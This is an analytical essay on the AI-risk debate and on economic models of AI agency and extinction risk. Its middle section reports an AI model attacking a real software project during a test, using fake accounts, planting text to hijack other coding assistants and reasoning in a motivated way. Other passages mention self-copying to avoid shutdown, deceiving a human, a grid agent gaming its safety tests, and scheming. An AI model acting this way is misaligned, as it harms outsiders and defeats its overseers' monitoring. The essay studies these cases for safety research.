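### Evidence, drives and diffusion

LeCun also objected that there was no real system to argue about. In 2019, he said, engineers trained essentially every AI system before giving it a task, so it could not depart from its training of its own accord. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that we can tell a better optimiser with a wrong objective would do more damage without knowing how it will achieve that objective. This is a good reply to someone who says nothing can be known in advance, but it does not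 show that engineers would build such an optimiser. Agents that plan and act over many steps now exist, and Li and colleagues have found that some break rules to meet their targets. LeCun's description of the field is therefore out of date, but this does not settle whether he was right to be confident that people can correct the systems.

Others still deny that AI systems have drives. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate the world's resources first. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that only something with a body it must maintain could care about its own survival. What a language model says has no effect on whether it continues to exist. Hinton disagreed, telling the magazine that instrumental convergence would lead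 a system to derive the goal of surviving from its other goals.

Di Paolo's argument is about caring, but Russell's coffee robot doesn't care about anything in Di Paolo's sense. It disables the person because it calculates that doing so serves its goal. Mitchell's objection is harder to answer. Like Thorstad, she points out that intelligent agents often hold back because they want other things too. Whether AI systems will show similar restraint depends on how engineers train them, which is hard to predict from the behaviour of people or of Russell's robot.

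Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based their objection on how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and from getting organisations to use those products. Like the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, they expect adoption to be slow, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a company would try out an AI system on small jobs before giving it a large one, and that a machine that took orders literally enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail at the small jobs. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and want defences outside the model as well as better training.

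Their argument is strongest when the machine is clumsy and has a badly chosen goal. A system that understood its situation could do small jobs well in order to be given the large one, as in Steinhardt's story of a model that behaves until its designers deploy it. Slow adoption gives people time to find such a system, but their tests may still miss it. Some dangers can also arise before adoption, because developers give agents tools and internet access while still testing them.

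### What changed minds after 2022

Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their positions in 2023. Hinton left Google that May and told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had expected human-level AI to take decades or more, but now thought it could arrive within twenty years and perhaps within a few.

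Better wording can't explain much of Bengio's change of mind, because he had already heard the argument from Russell in 2019, summarised it accurately and praised Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their objectives. He now revised his estimate of when AI would become very capable. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do far more than either man had expected, which is evidence for the first step of the argument, that AI becomes very capable. It was little evidence about whether such systems would seek power, and neither man said he had changed his mind because AI systems had started behaving as the argument predicts. LeCun, who expected engineers to keep control, saw the same products and remained a critic.

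Mitchell calls the instrumental argument that Hinton gave Quanta Magazine "very old". Someone who already half accepted it might become alarmed just by expecting advanced AI sooner. The two famous converts' stated reasons suggest that progress in AI did more to change their minds than any new presentation of the argument, though two people are a tiny sample and people can be wrong about why they changed their minds.

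### Misbehaviour as evidence

In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it. "This thing really doesn't want to be shut down," he said. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the chatbot that it should achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email that explained how it might copy itself. The magazine found similar instructions behind the story that GPT-4 had tricked a worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it a false name, an account and a credit card.

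Sceptics most often answer such findings by saying that the system did what people set it up to do. That is a good answer to these two stories as speakers usually tell them. How well it answers newer cases depends on what the researchers asked the system to do.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and planted text meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The attack failed and did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored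 Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic also considered the behaviour severe.

Sceptics can point to the test conditions, since UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Cyber Daily adds that the testers had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. Mythos 5 also described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. What a model does when it believes it is playing a game may be weak evidence of what it would do outside one. In separate incidents that July, Anthropic had told its models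 that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from there. The team took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses from the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, most of its answers described an attack as out of bounds and harmful to a real person. When allowed to continue after sixteen additions, it still attacked in every run.

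When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. LeCun had said in 2019 that designers could easily avoid dangerous behaviour with simple terms in the objective. This safeguard was an instruction in a summary rather than a term in an objective, but it worked most of the time and sometimes failed, which is similar to what each side might have expected. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a developer would usually put such a rule in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

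Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

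Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Every reason the team classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning to check whether its actions are safe.

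These results weaken the objection that Mythos 5 simply thought it was in a game, but they don't rule it out, because the follow-up runs were also simulations and a model could have noticed. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation, since some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

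Mitchell grants that a system with access to a person's bank account could cause a catastrophe even if it is "just role-playing". Whether the system has a goal of its own makes no difference to the person who loses the money, but it matters to the AI risk argument. A role-playing system may stop when someone gives it a different role, while a system pursuing a goal has a reason to continue.

The incident is good evidence that a model can pursue its assigned task by means people never intended, including an attack on people outside the test. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, because better isolation of the test could have prevented the attack whatever the model's goals were. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise call for stronger barriers and monitoring. A sceptic can also cite Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026). Their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed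 sabotage of safety research in four models.

Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project to finish a hacking exercise. The reports do not describe it as trying to keep itself running or to gain resources for later use, so the July attack did not demonstrate the self-copying and shutdown avoidance that Rosenberg and colleagues had asked their participants about.

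## How economists received AI risk as an agency problem

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that economists see alignment as a form of principal-agent problem with two kinds of cost. The principal loses when the agent departs from the principal's goals, and must also pay for supervision. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent theory to argue against Christiano's account of how people might lose control of AI.

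### Paying for effort nobody can see

Suppose a retailer hires a buyer to win a deal with a supplier. She has an 80% chance of success if she prepares thoroughly and 40% if she doesn't, and preparing costs her the equivalent of 10 in time and trouble. The retailer sees whether the deal goes through but not whether she prepared. She has no savings, so he can't fine her for failing.

A flat wage gives her no reason to prepare. If the retailer offers a bonus *b* for success, she expects 0.8*b* − 10 with preparation and 0.4*b* without it, so she prepares only if 0.4*b* is at least 10. The smallest bonus that works is 10/0.4 = 25. Her expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20 for work that costs her 10, leaving a surplus of 10 that economists call an agency rent. If he could watch her work, he would pay only 10. If he could fine her, he could also avoid the rent by paying 15 for success and charging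 10 for failure, for an average payment of 10 when she prepares.

If the deal is worth 100 to the retailer, he keeps 80 − 20 = 60 on average with the bonus, compared with 70 if he could watch her and 40 if he offered no bonus. If the deal is worth only 40, the bonus would leave him with 12, so he does better to offer none, accept less effort from her and keep 16. He then pays no rent, but he keeps less than the 22 he would have if he could watch her.

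Four assumptions keep the principal's losses small. He and the agent can both see whether the deal succeeded. A court enforces the contract, so she can't simply take the money. The worst outcome is no deal, in which case he loses only the opportunity. He also knows everything she might do, because the model gives her only two options.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson had earlier argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, that a sudden AI takeover did not fit the history of economic growth. In the 2019 Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argued that the slower catastrophe Christiano described was also inconsistent with the research on agency.

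Hanson expected rents and losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. In the buyer example, if the deal is worth 200 and preparation costs 20, the buyer's rent doubles to 20, but the retailer's share also doubles, to 120. He read Christiano as predicting that losses would outgrow gains until people were far worse off than if they had never used AI. He knew of no support for this in the academic literature on agency, although Google Scholar then listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".

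Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier and when agents can coordinate more easily, but not when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Hanson pointed out that most models already assume agents are perfectly rational, and so "infinitely smart", and that rents usually stay modest. A more able agent can also benefit the principal. If preparation raised the buyer's chance of success to 90%, the necessary bonus would fall to 10/0.5 = 20, her rent would fall to 8, and the retailer would keep 72 instead of 60.

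Hanson also asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspected that the child would do better with more capable agents. He allowed that AI might be a special case, but thought that anyone who claimed so should argue for it. Like Ng, he doubted that people could usefully solve such problems so far in advance.

Some of the factors on Hanson's list could apply strongly to AI. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than human employees do, and developers may not understand how the model reaches decisions. These factors could raise agency rents, but they don't by themselves explain how the principal could be ruined.

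### Kings and regents

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, took up the example of the child ruler. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Adult rulers have lost power to their advisers too. Armstrong argued that by looking at economics instead of politics, Hanson had picked cases in which strong institutions punish agents who go too far, and that agents who can escape punishment sometimes take everything.

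Armstrong's list of deposed kings shows that an agent can ruin a principal when no court stands above them both, but it doesn't show that clever regents are more dangerous than dull ones. One of his readers pointed out that we would need to compare how often regents depose children with how often advisers depose adults. If the rates were similar, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser might matter little. Armstrong also thought we couldn't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI systems, but he treated that as a separate question, which Hanson's argument had not addressed.

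### What the agency models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), after consulting Christiano, Hanson and several economists. They concluded that the existing models provide little evidence for or against either Christiano's story or the older one, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than people.

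Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, and so grow richer and more influential as a group. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People might be wealthier than before and still lose their say over the future. Any violent conflict would come later, after the systems had done the work and collected the rents. The buyer's model likewise ends when she receives her bonus and does not cover what she does with her savings. Carlier and Davidson admit that Hanson's reading was reasonable, since Christiano's original post had not made his view clear.

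The older story depends on an action the principal hasn't thought of. Suppose the buyer can secure the deal for certain, with no preparation, by secretly signing a guarantee that will cost the retailer 1,000. Preparing honestly earns her an expected 10 after her effort, while the guarantee earns her 25. The retailer, who would have kept 60 on average, ends up with 100 − 25 − 1,000 = −925. She gains 15 by switching, while he loses 985. The agent's rent is therefore a poor measure of the damage, because her gain would be the same however large a cost the example assumed for the retailer.

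If the retailer knew about the guarantee and couldn't prevent it, he would offer no bonus and expect to keep 40. He loses heavily only because he doesn't know. Almost all agency models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson a similar example, in which someone rewards an AI system for cutting carbon dioxide and doesn't realise that one way of doing it would kill everyone. Garrett said that the result follows so directly from the assumptions that economists may have seen little point in studying it. He added that nobody should take the literature as showing that such incentives cannot arise.

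Garrett's example also answers Hanson's point about infinitely smart agents. The buyer in the first version is perfectly rational, but she only has to choose between preparing and not preparing. That choice doesn't require the kind of intelligence Carlier and Davidson describe, because they expect a more intelligent AI system to think of more actions, including some its principal has never considered.

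Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning could be more limited than the agent's. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Carlier and Davidson don't explain how they searched, so they may have missed some papers, but the contract theorist Takuro Yamashita agreed that such models are rare. Small changes in a model's assumptions also change its results a great deal. *Contract Theory*, a standard textbook they quote, says there are very few general results about the best form of contract.

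The same textbook assumes a legal system in which any lawful contract "will be enforced perfectly by a court". Carlier and Davidson accept Armstrong's point for cases where people are too weak to punish an AI system, but they think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people. They also expect people to stop using systems that they can't hold to an agreement. That is too optimistic, because a system that behaves well until it no longer has to, like the one in Steinhardt's thought experiment, would give its users no reason to stop using it.

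### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in the comments that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, only said that people who think AI is radically different from other agents should have to argue for that view. He regarded "models are brittle" and "models are limited" as complaints that anyone could make about any theory. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and he argued that economists would have had plenty of reason to model this if it mattered much. He added that a simple model can still be useful, as supply and demand shows. He concluded that people who believe AI makes unawareness far more dangerous should build the models.

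The reviewers replied that the older story does involve unawareness on a far larger scale than in ordinary life. They counted this against the story, but said such unawareness follows fairly naturally if AI systems suddenly become much more intelligent than people.

Hanson is right that a model can be useful even though it simplifies. But when a model assumes that the principal knows every option, the lack of nasty surprises in its results is no evidence that they won't happen. His best evidence, from outside the models, is that people constantly rely on doctors, lawyers and fund managers who know far more than they do, and it rarely ruins them. This is reason to doubt that superior ability alone is enough to cause disaster. But these professionals also face courts, rivals and licensing boards, so their record is much weaker evidence about agents that none of those could restrain.

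Hanson translated Christiano's argument into economic terms himself, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain why he rejected it. However, he at first thought Christiano was predicting enormous rents, and the translation may have encouraged this reading, because economists studying agency problems usually measure rents.

### Models in which the principal is ruined

Two computer scientists soon published a principal-agent model with the kind of result that Hanson had not found. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell 2021) gives the example of a platform that cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of its community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the platform's scores on these four goals can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total score is 20, with 5 on each goal. If the platform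 rewards an AI system only for the first two scores, the system raises each of them to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to their minimum. If that minimum is 0, the total is 14.1.

That result is poor but not ruinous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome can become arbitrarily bad if the neglected scores can fall far enough, gains elsewhere can't make up for the fall, and the system pursues the same incomplete goal as far as it can. In their model, the human benefits from being able to revise the goal at regular intervals.

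In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) challenge Hanson's claim about ability more directly. In their model, an agent acting at random does little harm, while a highly capable agent with a fixed, imperfect goal causes a catastrophe. They describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still leaves people better off than they would be without the agent.

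Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about human preferences that a safe goal would have to contain. This minimum depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that 1 is the best possible result, anything below 0.5 is catastrophic, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any given outcome. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which would be no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect far more extreme inputs in practice. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. They relax this assumption in a second theorem and argue that the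 difficulty would probably remain.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

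An agency model can include a catastrophe if its author allows for one. Treating AI risk as an agency problem helped economists recognise it, because they already knew that agents exploit gaps in their instructions. It also brought in the assumptions that courts always work, that the agent's options can be completely listed, and that the principal's losses are limited. Under all three assumptions, the permanent loss of control that the AI risk argument predicts cannot happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem has the opposite bias, because nobody in it revises the goal when things start to go wrong. The two sides mainly need evidence about how well people would detect and correct problems in AI systems much more capable than themselves, and none of these models provides it.

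### A friendlier translation

Hanson used agency theory to question predictions of an AI catastrophe, but others have used it to explain why alignment is hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to incomplete contracts. In their example, a robot that earns a reward for each box it moves knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same written contract walks around the vase because she knows her employer could charge her for it or dismiss her, and because she would feel guilty.

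No simple rule about vases would solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical supplies for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be right, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They say fines and dismissals are hard to apply to machines, and hope designers can build in something like the worker's conscience. This approach relies less on courts than Hanson's does, but it requires developers to give a system the right motives, which is the original alignment problem.

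They also apply a result about employment contracts to AI. When circumstances change, an employer may have to pay a worker to accept a new contract. Similarly, people who discover that they gave a powerful AI system the wrong reward might have to compensate it for accepting a better one. This is close to the claim that such a system would resist changes to its goal, but in economic terms, compensation could overcome that resistance, though only if people can still withhold something the system wants.

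Gillian Hadfield later brought this account to economists with Andrew Koh, an economist at MIT, in a chapter for a handbook on transformative AI. Hadfield and Koh describe alignment as a case of "the unavoidable incompleteness of contracts" and conclude that we can't be sure what AI agents are optimising. They warn economists against simply relabelling the people in their models as AI. As a reason for caution, they mention a language model that other researchers trained to write insecure code and that also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

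In the standard model, the employer knows what the worker wants and can't change it. AI developers can change what a system wants, but they don't know exactly what it ends up wanting. Laziness may therefore be the easiest part of the problem, since Hadfield and Koh note that designers could in principle build agents with no wish to shirk. The buyer would then not need to offer a bonus, but the retailer would still have to worry about the secret guarantee.

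Hadfield and Koh also treat enforcement as something people have yet to build. An AI agent has no legal identity, so they discuss registering agents to a responsible person, or letting agents own assets that a court could seize. They also ask whether some agents might be too dangerous to allow into markets. They thank several economists for comments, including Daron Acemoglu and the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole. The subject had therefore reached well-known members of the profession, though commenting on a draft doesn't mean agreeing with it.

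Other economists have used the same tools on narrower problems. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) study software that sorts cases into categories, and find that a common adjustment gives it the right incentive for choosing a category but can weaken its incentive to learn. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reverse the usual roles: the AI system's choices are closer to what the employer wants, and the employer's difficulty is motivating the human.

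### Scheming as hidden action

More recent work applies agency theory to scheming, AI safety researchers' term for deliberate deception by AI systems. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists already have names for its two main forms. A system that secretly works against its user now is a case of moral hazard, or hidden action, like an employee who slacks off when nobody is looking. A system that behaves well to gain trust and use it later is a case of adverse selection, or hidden information, like a dealer who conceals a car's faults until after the sale. Rauba and colleagues therefore consider the AI safety terms "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion" unnecessary.

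The economic names come with possible remedies, such as audits, reputation scores and contests between agents. Economists had already praised one idea. Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024) welcomed a proposal by Eric Olav Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen to test an AI system repeatedly while preventing it from remembering earlier tests or knowing whether a task is real. If nine tasks in ten are tests, a misaligned system that can't tell tests from real tasks will usually expose itself when it misbehaves. In their model, the principal can screen out or discipline such a system as effectively as desired by running enough tests. The method still works if the system has partial clues about which tasks are real.

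These remedies assume that the principal can still act on what a test reveals. Rauba and colleagues also admit that it is unclear what a "contract" with an AI system would be. They suggest treating a model's public release as the start of the contract, so that a model that hides its aims before release resembles the dishonest car dealer. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real project during testing, before the contract would have started under this definition.

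Pinter's 2026 model raises the related question of why a firm's owner who knows what an AI agent wants would not write a contract that stops it from diverting resources. The agent in the model values the firm's expected profit as well as its own unauthorised task. In the baseline version, its score for the task also rises logarithmically, so each extra unit of diverted capacity is worth less to it than the one before. An agent that cared only about the unauthorised task would have neither reason to hold back.

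## How economists received extinction as a cost to be priced

Agency theory deals with how an AI system might come to harm the people it works for. Growth economists have mostly not studied that question. They take some chance of extinction as given and ask how much it would be worth paying or giving up to avoid it. The best-known attempts to answer this are two papers by Charles Jones of Stanford.

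### Faster growth and a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI technology that raises consumption per person by 10% for each year of use. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society has to choose how many years to use it.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for the well-being, or utility, that a person gets each year from consumption *c*:

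u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

A higher γ (gamma) means that extra consumption loses value faster. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets ū so that a year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, or about six times the roughly $40,000 she consumes in a year.

If her consumption today counts as 1, the formula for γ = 2 becomes 7 − 1/c, which gives her a utility of 6 now. Doubling her consumption would raise her utility to 6.5, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. For γ = 1 the formula becomes 6 + log c, which rises slowly but has no upper limit. Her utility would be 6.7 if her consumption doubled and 10 if her consumption grew 55-fold.

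Society should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth more than 10 years of consumption, which is the ratio of growth to risk (10%/1%). With γ = 1, that happens only after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today and have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and people have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

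If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5 times the average American's annual consumption, so the average American should never start the machine. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times her own consumption, so she would take the gamble.

In a second model, society decides once whether to use AI. AI would either raise growth permanently from 2% to 10% or make consumption infinite immediately, but first there is a one-time risk that it kills everyone. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

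| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction if consumption otherwise stayed at its current level. But ordinary growth would bring part of the gain without that risk, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

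Longer lives make far more difference than wealth. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) explains that people need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television. If AI cured cancer and heart disease, it would save lives as well as risk them, and in his model only the total risk of death matters. He admits that the model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as no better than a 10% chance of extinction. The many people who think extinction is much worse should accept less risk than the last column allows.

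### Which γ is right?

The results depend so heavily on γ that evidence about its value is more useful than another model. The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cites studies of how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. With γ = 2, someone whose consumption rises by 10% should pay about 23% more to avoid the same risk of death. In the studies, the increase is only 5% to 10%, which implies a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. In Jones's second model, a γ of 0.7 would justify accepting any risk short of certain extinction in return for permanent 10% growth.

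Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a γ above 1 because most estimates from other kinds of individual behaviour fall in that range. They also warn that nobody knows whether a number describing how one person spreads spending over a lifetime also describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Jones rejects values of 1 or less partly because he finds it unappealing that infinite consumption would then justify any gamble except certain death. This is a reasonable moral judgement, but it means the cautious result comes partly from choosing a formula that gives cautious answers.

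A lower growth forecast also lowers the acceptable risk. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5% a year around 2050 if AI advanced rapidly. Replacing 10% with 3.5% in Jones's formula, with γ = 2, gives an acceptable risk of about 2%. The median AI researcher's estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. An economist who expects only modest gains from AI therefore has less reason to accept the risk, unless she also thinks the researchers' estimate is far too high.

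### The price of one percentage point

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. At first he thought the question too open-ended for standard economics. He found a comparison in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

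He relies on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules.

At that price, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per head, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 5% to 10% of output each year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so an economist can accept it without caring about the distant future.

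Willingness to pay justifies spending only if the money would reduce the risk. In the baseline version of Jones's model, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending one full year's output would eliminate half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, or about $4.6 trillion a year in the United States, which would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

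Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he had chosen. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise this as a finding that the right amount "likely exceeds 1%". That conclusion depends on the ranges Jones chose. He let the risk vary evenly between 0% and 2%, but a sceptic would put most of the weight near zero.

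### Small risks and weak remedies

The baseline result seems sturdy when Jones makes one assumption at a time more pessimistic:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the avoidable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |

But any two of these three changes together reduce the best amount to zero. In his model, the first dollar is worth spending only if the product of four numbers exceeds 1. At the baseline, these are the power of spending over the decade (6.93), the avoidable share (0.5), the risk (0.01) and the value of the years people stand to lose, measured in years of consumption (122). Their product is 4.2. Halving the risk and lowering the avoidable share to 0.2 reduces it to 0.85.

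By the same test, with everything else at the baseline, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 0.24%. The sceptics in the eight-week debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised had a median estimate of 0.12% for the whole period up to 2100. Even if all of that risk came within the next ten years, the optimal spending in the model would be zero. For an AI researcher who puts the risk at 5%, it would be about a third of national output. The model cannot settle their dispute because the risk estimate is one of its inputs.

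Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" but asks what the investment would consist of. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI, so it may be impossible to set a safety budget separately from the pace of development. He also doubts the survey estimates that make a 1% risk look modest, and quotes Dietterich's criticism of the AI Impacts survey.

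Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly but shows how far governments are from following the model. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on protection from asteroids. Chevalier guesses that this reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population within ten years by 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that reduction saves about 4,100 expected lives, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's corresponding figure would be $7.5 million.

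Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 poll thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so disbelief is a poor explanation for the low spending on it. Chevalier suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Countries can also wait for others to pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. She expects this problem to be worse for AI. If rich countries restrained development, others could profit by continuing it and raise the risk again. A small safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a government has rejected the AI risk argument.

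Agrawal and colleagues credit Jones with giving a rational framework to a debate "often dominated by speculation and fear". His familiar vocabulary probably helped, but his analysis also requires readers to accept much less than the AI risk argument does. The 1% risk could come from terrorists who use AI to design a virus, a danger he mentions, and the same equations would work for an asteroid. An economist can accept the equations without holding any view on whether AI systems will seek power. The equations also leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, because death is the only catastrophe they include.

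### Would the growth arrive?

Some growth economists doubt that AI will become powerful enough, or advance suddenly enough, for these calculations to matter. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that innovation has mostly consisted of small improvements, made by many people and soon copied by others. Even the Industrial Revolution did not let a single workshop take over the world. He therefore saw little reason to expect one AI project to pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky replied that an AI system able to improve its own design could keep its gains to itself. He also pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet people have become vastly more powerful.

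Hanson's argument fits the historical record better, but no earlier technology redesigned itself, so the record may not apply. His argument also concerns only a sudden takeover by one system. The gradual loss of control that Christiano describes could happen even if innovations are small and widely shared.

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, stresses bottlenecks. As Agrawal and colleagues describe his work, even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would still depend on physical experiments, regulators and people willing to adopt new methods. Suppose a new drug takes four years of analysis and six years of trials. If AI made the analysis instant, the drug would still take six years. Ability across many tasks therefore matters more for growth than exceptional ability at a few.

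Bottlenecks are a good reason to expect slower growth, but they protect people less well from harm. Clinical trials delay a cure, but they don't delay someone who wants to release a pathogen. In Growiec and Prettner's model, human decision-making is itself the bottleneck, so growth can explode only if people hand the important decisions to machines. A firm that insists on human approval falls behind competitors that don't. Competition would therefore give people a reason to remove the bottleneck, which would keep the economy safe only until they did.

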